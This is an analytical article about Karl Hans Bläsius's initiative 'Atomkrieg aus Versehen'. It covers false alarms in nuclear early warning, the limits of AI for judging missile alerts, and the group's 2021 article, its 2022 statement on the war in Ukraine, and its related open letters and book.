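# The website "Atomkrieg aus Versehen": Karl Hans Bläsius's project on accidental nuclear war

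## The website: who runs it, when it began and what it publishes

"Atomkrieg aus Versehen" (accidental nuclear war) is the name of a German-language website and of the initiative behind it. Its founder is Karl Hans Bläsius, a computer scientist who was a professor for 27 years at Hochschule Trier, a university of applied sciences in western Germany. Several colleagues work on it with him, including Jörg Siekmann, a pioneer of German research on artificial intelligence (AI) and Bläsius's co-author since the 1980s. They use the term "accidental nuclear war" for one that starts through a technical fault, a false alarm or a misjudgement, without any state having planned it. They warn that the systems nuclear powers use to watch for incoming missiles could set off such a war, that the risk is rising, and that AI will not eliminate it.

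The argument needs four terms.

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews with which a state tries to detect a nuclear missile attack before the missiles land. It also includes listening sensors at sea that track submarines and ships, according to *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an overview from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt). Computers first classify the objects in the air and calculate their speed, altitude and heading, because missiles fly too fast for people to do this unaided. Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) write in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* that people then assess the report in crisis meetings, through several levels of alarm, and have to ask whether the pattern of the attack is plausible and whether the political situation makes an attack likely.

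A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. Causes have included faulty hardware, software errors, operators' mistakes, misread sensor data, unusual light effects from the sun or moon, and flocks of birds on radar. Bläsius and Siekmann believe that false alarms occur regularly and that the public normally doesn't hear about them. Many from the Cuban missile crisis and the early 1980s became public only decades later. The exceptions are alarms sent to many people by mistake, as in Hawaii in 2018 and at Ramstein, the American air base in Germany, in December 2020. This secrecy is a problem for the project's own case, because the known incidents are probably a small part of the total, and nobody outside the military can work out how large the total is or whether it is growing.

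Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Deterrence between the large nuclear powers rests on it, and Bläsius and Siekmann quote the slogan "whoever shoots first dies second." The capability also offers some protection against false alarms, since a government that trusts it can wait to see whether any missiles land before retaliating.

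Launch on warning gives up that protection. It means firing missiles in response to an alarm, before the reported attack has struck. Nuclear powers prepared this option for attacks that might destroy the weapons they would need for a second strike, and it leaves them a few minutes to decide. A government that launches in response to a false alarm starts a war and cannot call the missiles back. Bläsius and Siekmann point out that many past false alarms reported a mass attack, and that a state that believed such a report would be unlikely to reply with only one or two weapons. They name nuclear winter, a long, severe drop in temperatures caused by smoke from burning cities, as a possible result.

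### From document analysis to missile warning

Bläsius studied mathematics, physics and computer science at RWTH Aachen University, according to bidt's short biography, *Prof. Dr. Karl Hans Bläsius*. In *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a review of Bläsius's latest book, Marischka (2026) reports that Bläsius has done research on AI since 1981, first in Karlsruhe and then in Kaiserslautern with Siekmann, who supervised his 1986 doctorate. He also worked at the electrical company AEG, at IBM and at Dortmund University of Applied Sciences and Arts. He was a professor at Trier from 1990 to 2017 and still teaches there. As a professor he taught knowledge-based systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules written by people.

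Bläsius's research centred on document analysis, the automatic reading and sorting of paperwork, and start-ups used some of the results. Marischka notes that the new book, published in 2026, explains older forms of AI with examples from this field, such as character recognition and invoice processing. Programs that read invoices and programs that detect missiles both have to classify imperfect signals, and both sometimes get it wrong, but an accounts department can correct its mistakes at the end of the month.

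Bläsius has worked on early warning since 1983, a tense year. NATO was about to station new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and in September the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite report of five American missiles to be a false alarm, though the public learned of it only years later. In 1987 Bläsius and Siekmann published a first long treatment of the subject, the sixteen-page paper *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* (computer-based early-warning and decision systems), in *Informatik-Spektrum*, the journal of the German computing society.

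dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists only two journal articles by Bläsius, published 34 years apart, the second in 2021. He wrote both with Siekmann, and both are about nuclear early warning, so he took up the subject early in his career, well before he retired. Most of what he has written about it since 2021 has appeared outside the literature that computer scientists index, in a magazine, a policy series and books for a wider public.

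### Why the subject came back

For some years after 1987 the danger looked smaller. The Doomsday Clock, which experts at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* have used since 1947 to show how close to catastrophe they think the world is, stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991. The Cold War was over and governments were dismantling nuclear weapons. By early 2021 the clock stood at 100 seconds. Both figures come from *Dokumentation des SWR*, a notice by the German peace initiative Neue Entspannungspolitik about a television programme that the public broadcaster SWR showed on 25 March 2021. The programme was about whether AI could trigger a nuclear war, and the notice cites Bläsius as an AI expert. The clock only records a judgement, but it gives an idea of the climate in which he and Siekmann returned to their old subject in 2019, at first with short pieces for *Behörden Spiegel*, a German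 newspaper for public officials.

Some of Bläsius and Siekmann's reasons for expecting more danger concern the number of false alarms. They argue that there are clearly more nuclear powers now than in the 1980s, and that these states have early-warning systems or will build them. Sensor data has also become harder to interpret, because drones, satellites and space debris burning up in the atmosphere all produce signals that a crew can misunderstand. Attackers could tamper with a system's components or data through cyberattacks. bidt adds the newer possibility that an attacker could use deepfakes to impersonate a superior in the conference that assesses an alarm.

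Other reasons concern what happens after an alarm goes off. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to check it, and a growing number of sensors produces more data, so armed forces hand more of the work to computers. A crew in doubt assumes an error in calm times, but in a crisis, with threats on both sides, it may look for a cause, find one that seems plausible and believe the alarm is real. Bläsius and Siekmann expect more such crises, partly because climate change will make regions uninhabitable, drive people out of them and leave less water for those who remain.

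Some parts of this reasoning are stronger than others. Shorter warning times leave less time for checking, whatever else happens. The argument that climate change could lead to a misread missile report depends on several more steps. Scarcity has to cause conflict, and the conflict has to involve states with nuclear weapons, which most conflicts over water would not. Bläsius and Siekmann write that the risk will probably rise strongly over the coming years and decades, but they give no figure. It is hard to see where one would come from, because most false alarms are secret.

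### The site and its beginnings

The website was online by 27 February 2021. *Unintended nuclear war*, a short English article on AI in early warning that Bläsius and Siekmann published that day, mentions that they set up and maintain the site with several colleagues. The bidt biography of Bläsius places the founding in his retirement, and so not before 2017. Neither text gives a launch date.

Sources differ slightly on who began the website. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022), in *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg*, a statement on the war in Ukraine, call it the initiative that Professor Bläsius founded. *Karl Hans Bläsius*, an author note on the American news site Common Dreams, also describes him as the founder. The author note in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen*, however, calls him a "Mitinitiator" (co-initiator). Most likely, the idea was his and others helped to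 build the site from the start, which would also fit the "several colleagues" whom Bläsius and Siekmann mention but do not name in their English article.

Bläsius and his colleagues refer readers of their articles to the site for more information. *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* does so at the end of a passage on why the danger is easy to overlook. An accidental nuclear war would come without notice, as other technical accidents do, and could be under way within minutes. A government that plans a war leaves signs that others can read, such as troop movements or ultimatums, but a computer fault leaves none, so it can only be discussed beforehand. None of these texts describes how Bläsius and his colleagues have arranged the site, how often they add to it, or whether they keep a list of past false alarms there.

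Much of the group's work has appeared elsewhere. *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* came out in *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the magazine of an association of German computer professionals who campaign for peace and social responsibility. The statement on Ukraine is on the website of Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. Later in 2022, Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack published the edited volume *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen*, which also includes contributions from authors outside the initiative.

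Less material is available in English. Besides the short 2021 article, there is a translation of the statement, Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb's *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine* (2022), which uses the name "Accidental Nuclear War" for the initiative.

Bläsius has since set up a second website, "ki-folgen" (consequences of AI). The 2026 book is also broader, covering AI in war in general, with accidental nuclear war as one of its themes.

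### The people involved

Siekmann, born in 1941, gives the project standing in AI research. He earned a doctorate in the field at the University of Essex in 1976, when few people in Germany worked on it, and in 1983 he received the country's first professorship for computer science and AI, at Kaiserslautern. He helped found the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in 1989 and was a director there from 1991 to 2006, while also holding a chair at Saarland University. In 2019 the German computing society named him one of the ten most influential AI researchers. He also wrote one of the forewords to Bläsius's 2026 book.

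Michael Staack and Reiner Schwalb have backgrounds in security policy. Staack teaches international relations at Helmut Schmidt University and presides over WIFIS, a German academic forum on international security whose series includes the 2022 volume. Schwalb, a retired brigadier general, represented Germany's armed forces at its Moscow embassy as defence attaché. He is vice-president of the Gesellschaft für Sicherheitspolitik, a society for discussing security policy.

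Their presence matters because half of the argument is not about computers. Whether a crew or a head of state believes an alarm depends on what they expect of the other side, and a former attaché in Moscow knows more about that than a specialist in document analysis. Their presence also makes the project hard to classify as peace activism, although Bläsius has ties to it. Common Dreams lists him as a member of the scientific advisory board of the Erhard Eppler Circle, named after a Social Democratic politician who was prominent in the German peace movement.

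None of the four men appears to have served in an early-warning centre or built software for one, and what outsiders know about the structure of such systems comes mainly from American investigations and publications of the 1980s. Bläsius and Siekmann therefore base their argument on the poor data and very short time that any such system has to cope with. They can tell their readers little about the computers that the United States or Russia run today.

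## The 2021 article on artificial intelligence in missile early warning

Bläsius and Siekmann argued twice in 2021 that better software would not solve the problem of false alarms. In February, they asked in a three-page English article for the journal *KI* whether AI would make early-warning systems safer against them. Later that year, they gave their full reasoning in German in issue 4/2021 of *FIfF-Kommunikation*.

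Bläsius and Siekmann argue that launch on warning allows only a few minutes, too little time for people to sift the growing volume of sensor data. Programs therefore take over more of the work and prepare the decisions that people still make. Whether or not these programs are called intelligent, Bläsius and Siekmann object that the data are uncertain, vague and incomplete for humans and machines alike.

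### Car owners, heavy cars and birds

They explain these words with everyday examples, starting with a rule that has none of the faults: if x is the child of y, and y is the child of z, then x is the grandchild of z. Applying this rule to correct facts gives a correct result.

The rule that the owner of a car is the person currently using it is often right, but the owner's child may have borrowed the car, or the owner may be a company. The rule holds only with some probability, and so does anything a program infers from it.

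The statement that a heavy car needs a lot of fuel has a different fault. It is vague, because "heavy" and "a lot" have no exact boundaries. Programs can handle vague terms by giving a statement any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so a family car might count as heavy to degree 0.4 and a van to degree 0.8. The brightness and size of a sensor signal are vague in the same way.

A program with incomplete information has to assume the normal case. If it has only the fact that x is a bird, it concludes that x can fly. It has to withdraw that conclusion if it then receives the fact that x is an ostrich, and AI researchers have developed logical methods for this. But a program can detect a wrong conclusion only when the conclusion contradicts something else in its data, so the error remains if the program never receives the fact about the ostrich. Much of the article's argument depends on this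 limit.

In missile warning, a bright flash over a missile field would normally indicate a launch, and a radar that detects nothing a few minutes later would contradict this. Bläsius and Siekmann doubt that a crew can always rely on such a check. Some signals fail to appear, new manoeuvrable missiles may evade detection, and manufacturers sell jamming equipment designed to hide aircraft from air defences. If the radar detects nothing, there may be no missile, or the radar may have missed it.

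Crews also use what they know about politics. In October 1960 an American crew dismissed an alarm because the Soviet leader was visiting New York. A program without such knowledge would treat every alarm as equally dangerous, even in peacetime. To avoid this, it would have to process political judgements, which are even less certain than radar data.

Bläsius and Siekmann give the example of Preview, a project that the German armed forces began in March 2018 to predict crises and wars with AI. Its sources include market prices, crime rates, opinions on social networks and intelligence reports. They think it could be useful, and they know of no link to nuclear early warning. But they raise the speculative but plausible concern that officials assessing an alarm might one day have such a forecast in front of them, and that a prediction of war could persuade them that the alarm was real.

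### Can a crew check the machine?

Automatic recognition often uses hundreds of features, and the system usually can't give staff a simple reason for its result. Even if it listed the features, nobody could go through them in a few minutes. According to the bidt overview, staff "can only believe what the machine delivers." If so, the machine in effect decides, even when a rule says a human must.

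The American false alarms of June 1980 suggest that part of the problem predates AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A 47-cent chip had caused the error by randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD, the command that evaluates the data from all the sensors.

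NORAD gave an all-clear at 2:28. The officers could also see data directly from some satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer took the matter to a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57. Three days later, the fault recurred while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

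"Can only believe" is too strong for this case. The officers could and did check the display, and nobody came close to launching a missile. But they kept giving weight to the display even though better evidence contradicted it, so lack of time was not their only difficulty. A call to NORAD might help less with an AI-generated assessment, because the people there might not know how the program had reached it.

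### Recall, precision and the alarm threshold

According to Marischka, Bläsius's 2026 book describes the same difficulty using two measures from computer science. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. Adjusting the alarm threshold can improve one but worsen the other.

An invented example illustrates this for missile warning. Suppose that sensors register 10,000 harmless events a year, and that the system mistakes 0.1% of them for attacks and detects 99% of real attacks. It would then raise 10 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, or one a year, but the system might then detect only 90% of real attacks. Precision would be poor at both settings because real attacks are so rare. If one came in a hundred years, the looser setting would have produced about 1,000 false alarms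 by then and the stricter one about 100.

According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year in 1979 and 1980 about signals that might be missiles, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be a possible threat to North America. So people and computers together dismissed well over nine in ten at the lowest level. There were also two or three computer or communication faults a year, which nobody recorded before June 1980.

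A good engineering answer to the invented example is to require a second sensor to confirm each alarm. If the second sensor also errs in 0.1% of cases, and its errors are independent of the first's, both will be wrong in one case in a million. With 10,000 events a year, that is one false alarm in a hundred years. Recall would fall only slightly, from 99% to 98%.

The value of checking several sources depends on whether their errors are independent. Bläsius and Siekmann address this in only one sentence, where they say that nobody can guarantee a check against several independent sources. The 1980 chip failure supports them. The faulty chip sat between NORAD and the other command centres, so more satellites would not have kept the false numbers off the screens.

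### Petrov and Flight 752

Bläsius and Siekmann compare two incidents, one in which a human probably did better than a machine would have and one in which a machine might have done better. They don't claim that people are better judges than machines.

The first is Petrov's decision in September 1983 to treat a satellite report of five American missiles as a false alarm. A check had shown that the satellite was working, and regulations required him to pass the warning on. He thought five missiles were too few for an American attack. Bläsius and Siekmann add that he hoped it was a false alarm and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. They write in German that a machine would possibly have judged the attack to be real. The English article omits "possibly" and adds that the AI system would have started the counterattack.

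Petrov also had technical reasons for his conclusion. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) adds that the system was new and had registered sunbeams passing through clouds as missiles. A program connected to the radar could have reached the same conclusion. A programmer could even have included Petrov's rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but it would not have helped in June 1980, when the screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

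Bläsius and Siekmann also write that Petrov prevented a nuclear strike and counterstrike. He made a good decision under pressure, but this claim goes too far. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes Petrov's post, Serpukhov-15 near Moscow, as meant to give Soviet leaders a few minutes to decide whether to react. At least three further levels of command stood between the post and a decision. The Soviet Union also planned at the time to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before firing. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary order to ready the forces.

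The other incident is the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, with 176 people on board. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down the airliner near Tehran. Bläsius and Siekmann think the unit's crew mistook it for a cruise missile because they expected an American attack. They suggest that a machine might have relied on the size of the radar signal and checked the flight plans.

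Official inquiries make this less clear. According to Iran's own report, as summarised in WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), the unit had moved without realigning its radar, and its operator reported an unknown object to his command but got no answer. Canadian investigators, in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), thought the radar was probably misaligned by 105 degrees. The aircraft would then have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, when it was coming from Tehran's airport in the south-east. A computer using the same bearings would have made the same error about the aircraft's direction.

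Bläsius and Siekmann's point about the size of the radar signal is better supported, since a launcher of this type in good working order should let its operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile. Their point about flight plans is less certain. The Iranian military had cleared the flight for take-off, but the Canadian investigators could not find out whether anyone had told the unit. If nobody had, a computer there would have lacked the information too.

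The operator also appears to have fired without the approval he needed. The investigators put much of the blame on the authorities, who had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open. According to their report, an Iranian general said the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that morning and warned all units. The United States had launched none, so the crew's fear of an attack came partly from false alarms, which undermines the contrast between nervous humans and reliable machines.

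Neither incident shows how an AI system would have performed, because there was none to compare. Both support the German article's more cautious claim that nobody can say in general whether a human or a machine will judge better. Human judgment depends heavily on who is on duty and their state of mind, while a machine's judgment depends on the features programmers chose or the data used to train it. Nobody can foresee how those features or data will affect the machine's judgment in a particular alarm.

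### Hawaii and Ramstein

Bläsius and Siekmann mention the alarms in Hawaii and at Ramstein only in passing. Neither alarm began with a sensor misidentifying something harmless as a missile.

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with a drill, according to preliminary findings of the US Federal Communications Commission (Wiley 2018, *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*). At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded message to the officers who had just come on duty. It began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill." One officer heard only that sentence and at 8:07 sent a missile alert to phones, radios and televisions across the state. No second person had to confirm it, and the software showed the same prompt for tests and real alerts. A correction went out over the same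 channels 38 minutes later.

The FCC concluded in its final report that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. But US Pacific Command knew all along that there had been no launch. The alert frightened the public but did not mislead anyone who could have ordered a nuclear strike, so it is weak evidence about early-warning systems.

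The Ramstein incident is more relevant. On 12 December 2020 the base's command post received a report of a real missile launch, and people were told over loudspeakers to take cover from an aerial attack. In statements published in The War Zone's *Ramstein Air Base In Germany Experiences Potential Incoming Missile Scare*, the US Air Force confirmed that there had been a launch and that staff had judged it within minutes to be part of an exercise. American defence officials thought the cause was probably four missiles that a Russian submarine had test-fired from the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, according to KVIA's *Russian missile drill triggers false alarm at US military base in Germany*. The satellites had apparently worked correctly. The staff at Ramstein needed to know where the missiles were going and why they had been fired, and even a perfect launch detector could not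 have told them why.

### AI as an aid, and the human in the decision

Messmer gives the case for using AI. It can recognise patterns faster and analyse more data than people can, and if that gives leaders more time to decide, the risk of escalation falls. Bläsius and Siekmann partly agree. They say only computers can classify fast-moving objects in time, and they consider AI useful for reconnaissance and political assessment. But they also expect new weapons to keep shortening the warning time, which could cancel out any time gained by using AI.

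Bläsius and Siekmann also reply that engineers cannot improve a nuclear early-warning system as they improve cars with driver assistance, by learning from accidents. When a Tesla mistook a truck's tarpaulin for open road, for example, the manufacturer corrected the error afterward. Until a real attack happens, engineers can test an early-warning system only in simulations. Messmer, who is more hopeful about AI, also points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train a system on, and that data from other crises may train it to respond to the wrong signals.

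Outsiders know little about which AI systems nuclear powers have installed. Messmer writes that armed forces use AI mainly to support decisions. In *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht* (the human at the key is not enough), Fersen (2026) cites the peace research institute SIPRI, which sees possible uses in early warning, reconnaissance and communication. SIPRI names unreliable output, cyberattacks and a lack of good data as limits.

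Governments have mostly responded with promises that humans will stay in control. Messmer notes that by June 2025 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and she wanted the other nuclear powers to join them. In 2023, American politicians introduced a bill to deny federal money to autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without proper human control. Bläsius doubts in his book that such limits can last. The EU's general AI law sets no such limits. Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), an essay mainly about conventional war, points out that the AI Act of 2024 excludes the military.

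Many Germans demand that no machine should decide to kill people. Bläsius and Siekmann want the same rule for responses to a missile alarm, but they don't expect human control to be enough. Fersen, writing for the Erhard Eppler Circle, to which Bläsius has ties, explains that the officers who turn the launch keys can verify that an order is genuine, but not that the attack behind it is real. If a faulty analysis convinces the leadership, missiles can be launched even when every safeguard against an unauthorised launch works. Fersen also warns that several matching reports prove little if they all come from the same corrupted source.

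A ban on automatic launch is still worth having because it allows someone to refuse to launch, but it does not improve the information that person receives.

### Is launch on warning untenable whoever decides?

Bläsius and Siekmann end the German article by writing that the survival of humanity must not depend on the decision of one person or one machine. They therefore reject any plan to fire before the enemy's missiles land, whether people, computers or both decide.

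This conclusion depends on two premises, that a false alarm could pass every check and that the damage would be total and irreversible. The known incidents only partly support the first, since somebody recognised each of these nuclear alarms as false in time. But nobody can promise that this will always happen, and the article's account of poor data explains why. The discussion of AI matters to the conclusion only because, without it, someone might hope that better software would make launch on warning safe.

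In the article, Bläsius and Siekmann don't weigh the danger of a false alarm against the danger of giving up launch on warning. If a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike gave it up, an enemy might be more tempted to attack that state in a crisis. Their conclusion is persuasive for a state whose submarines would survive a first strike, because it can wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate. Before giving up launch on warning, a state with a few missiles in known places would have to hide or protect them better, or accept that it might lose them.

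The Soviet posture of 1983 makes Petrov's alarm a weaker example of a near-catastrophe, but it supports the case against launch on warning. Geography gave Soviet planners too little warning time, so they had little choice but to build their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. During the 1980s they began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but only after the first warheads had exploded on Soviet soil.

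## The statement of February 2022 on Ukraine and the book that followed

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb issued a short statement on whether the war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, possibly by accident. The statement deals more with expectations and how a war changes them than the 2021 article, which dealt mainly with what computers and crews can determine.

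### Deterrence and deliberate use

Staack and colleagues call the invasion a clear breach of international law. They first discuss deterrence, which they say can prevent wars but played no role here because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. This overlooks Russia's deterrence of NATO, which mattered from the first day. According to a later analysis by SWP (2022), a Berlin research institute for foreign and security policy, Russia aimed its nuclear rhetoric above all at keeping Western governments from intervening directly, and the West neither intervened directly nor questioned that limit.

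Staack and colleagues think the threshold for deliberate use remains high even in wartime, but that smaller nuclear weapons could lower it. A nuclear power might also consider using its weapons if it faced defeat in a conventional war or felt its existence was in danger. They write that Russia's strategy papers allow nuclear use when the state's existence is at stake, whether the causes are military or economic, so very severe sanctions or cyberattacks could raise the risk. Nobody can say where the limit lies, because damage can range continuously from minimal to total and the leadership has wide discretion over where to draw the line.

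This goes further than Russia's June 2020 doctrine, which covered conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence, but not economic pressure. The doctrine also listed reliable information about a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia as a condition for nuclear use. Staack and colleagues don't mention this condition, although it is the one closest to their subject. Their account is also out of date, because Putin announced changes to the doctrine on 25 September 2024 that added to the conditions for nuclear use, according to IMI, a German research group critical of the military.

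On 27 February 2022, the day before the statement, Russia had put its "deterrence forces" on alert. It had also done so in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and nothing happened. In the German version, Staack and colleagues compare this to a risky manoeuvre in traffic, where a driver who gets away with it once may take more risks until there is a serious accident. The English version omits the comparison but keeps the conclusion. They are right that one harmless alert proves little, though it is no evidence of growing recklessness either. Escalation also depends on how the other side responds. Horovitz and Wachs (2022), in *Russlands nukleare Drohgebärden im Krieg gegen die Ukraine*, note that Russia had held an exercise with its nuclear forces shortly before the invasion, but that Washington did not raise its own alert level in response.

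### Why a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis

The statement then discusses accidents. A state with second-strike capability can wait after an alarm, and Staack and colleagues write that accepted principles would lead one to expect it to do so. But the decision depends on the head of state, and they see no guarantee that a leader will follow such principles in a war.

They give four reasons why a leader might launch on warning, and several could apply at once. An immediate counterstrike is much easier and more effective than one launched after the enemy's warheads have landed. A leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe the alarm. The country may be in such distress that its leader was considering a nuclear attack anyway. The leader may also want to give the order personally rather than leave it to others after a strike he or she might not survive.

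Only the expectation of an attack affects whether the leader believes the alarm, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong this effect can be. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a detector raises an alarm in 99% of real attacks and in 0.1% of cases where there is no attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance that the alarm is real is:

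0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | The same, if a second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91% | about 9% |

The last column assumes that the second sensor is as good as the first and that its errors are independent.

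Every row assumes the same detector. A crew that dismisses its alarm in calm times will be right 999 times in 1,000, but in a crisis the same alarm is as likely to be real as false. If a second sensor detects nothing, a real attack becomes much less likely in every row, but a leader who already thought an attack fairly likely would still face a 9% chance that missiles were on their way.

If the chance of an attack has risen to one in a thousand, the crew is right to take the alarm more seriously, but half of such alarms are still false, so accidental war remains a danger. The danger is greater if fear has pushed the leader's estimate far above the true figure. A leader who puts the chance at one in a hundred when it is really one in a million will be 91% sure that an alarm is real when it is almost certainly false. Nobody knows the true figure on a given day, so nobody can correct the leader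 with confidence.

A high probability still doesn't oblige anyone to launch. A state whose submarines would survive can wait even when the probability is 91%. The other three reasons matter here because they could lead someone who has come to believe the alarm to stop waiting.

### Cyberattacks and a wider war

Staack and colleagues expected Russia to answer sanctions and arms deliveries with serious cyberattacks. Hacker groups or individuals might also attack, and since investigators usually can't tell who was responsible, each side would probably blame the other. NATO and Russia could then be in direct confrontation in cyberspace even if their soldiers never fought each other. Staack and colleagues warned that, as a result, errors in early-warning systems could "very easily lead to an accidental nuclear war."

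"Very easily" is too strong, because a cyberattack would have to worsen relations or disturb the warning system, a false alarm would have to occur at about the same time, and people would have to believe the alarm and act on it within minutes. The weaker claim that cyberattacks make crews more inclined to expect the worst is plausible and follows from the argument about expectation.

Staack and colleagues consider a war between NATO and Russia the most dangerous case. The losing side might use nuclear weapons deliberately, and every false alarm would fit what its crews already expected. The American Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also regards an unplanned war as the greater danger, and its *Blundering into a nuclear war in Ukraine* describes unintentional use as the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin. Its invented scenario starts with two Ukrainian fighter aircraft heading for an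 emergency landing in Romania and a Russian anti-aircraft unit on alert. An accidental war could therefore also start with an incident at the front, without any fault in a missile-warning computer.

### What the statement asks for

Staack and colleagues call for de-escalation and for closer contact between the Russian and American military leaderships, which the two heads of state would have to approve. Their model is General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer during the handover from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. They write that he averted the danger of an accidental nuclear conflict by keeping in touch with his Chinese counterpart. That probably gives him too much credit, since there is no public evidence that either side was close to a launch. But the advice suits the problem, because a call between officers who know each other can lower the expectation of an attack, which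 makes a false alarm easier to recognise. A call between strangers would help less, because a government planning an attack would also deny it.

The statement does not include a demand that states give up launch on warning, although Bläsius and Siekmann had rejected the practice only months earlier, and it proposes no changes to the warning systems. The EASLG, a group of former officials and experts from Europe and North America, had been more specific in June 2021, when it called on all nuclear-weapon states to review their command systems internally and to strengthen safeguards against cyber threats and against unauthorised, inadvertent or accidental use (EASLG 2023). A government can carry out such a review alone, even during a war, without trusting its opponent.

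Advice to Washington and Moscow also gives German readers little to act on. Friedensgutachten's *Abrüsten statt Wettrüsten* (2022), a chapter in the yearly report of Germany's peace research institutes, recommends that Berlin use its role in NATO to argue for nuclear restraint, including in the alliance's direct response to Russian threats.

### The open letters of 2021

Bläsius had supported much more far-reaching demands a year earlier. On 26 April 2021, while the parties were writing their programmes for that autumn's federal election, the German partners of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) sent open letters to the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens. Bläsius signed both for the initiative "Atomkrieg aus Versehen", alongside Greenpeace, church groups and peace organisations. Staack, Schwalb and Siekmann did not sign either letter.

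Both letters appear in Darmstädter Signal's *Offene Briefe an SPD und Grüne* (2021). The signatories wanted Germany to ratify the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which had come into force that January, and to press its NATO partners for early disarmament talks. They also wanted it to end nuclear sharing, under which German pilots would drop American bombs stored at Büchel in western Germany. They wanted the United States to withdraw the bombs without stationing any in central or eastern Europe instead, and the defence ministry to cancel its plan to buy 30 F/A-18F aircraft to carry them. As an interim step, they asked the SPD to support observer status at the treaty's first conference. According to a survey they cite, 80% of Germans favoured joining the treaty.

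Both parties entered government that December. Germany attended the first conference as an observer but did not join the treaty. In March 2022 the government chose the American F-35 to carry the bombs.

Only the letter to the Greens asks the federal government to distance itself clearly from deterrence. It also cites with approval the view of the Green politician Katja Keul that the whole system is unfit for purpose, because any use of nuclear weapons would break international law and in 1996 the International Court of Justice condemned even the threat of it. The court was more cautious than that. It left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake, which is close to the situation that worried Staack and colleagues in 2022.

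Ten months after signing this letter, Bläsius signed a statement that credits deterrence with preventing wars. The two positions are compatible up to a point. In the 2021 article for FIfF, the association of computer professionals, he and Siekmann had argued that deterrence has prevented the deliberate use of nuclear weapons but does not protect against an accidental war. Someone who believes this can credit deterrence with that success and still want to get rid of it. Bläsius and Siekmann had also written their short English article of February 2021 in honour of the ban treaty.

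But the letters never mention false alarms or early-warning systems. Their arguments concern the humanitarian consequences, the law, the cost and a renewed arms race. *Nukleare Abschreckung* (Hall and Balzer 2021), an ICAN briefing from the same summer, likewise treats deterrence as an outdated idea that most states reject. Xanthe Hall also signed the letters. The bombs at Büchel have little to do with launch on warning, since aircraft would have to carry them to their targets. Removing them might reduce tension, but the United States and Russia would still have missiles they could fire within minutes of an alarm.

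### The edited volume

The statement became the last chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* (artificial intelligence and nuclear threats), a book of just over 70 pages edited by the three men. The book begins with a chapter by Bläsius and Siekmann on AI in early warning and one by Bläsius on the risk and consequences of accidental nuclear war. Four guests contribute the next 30 pages.

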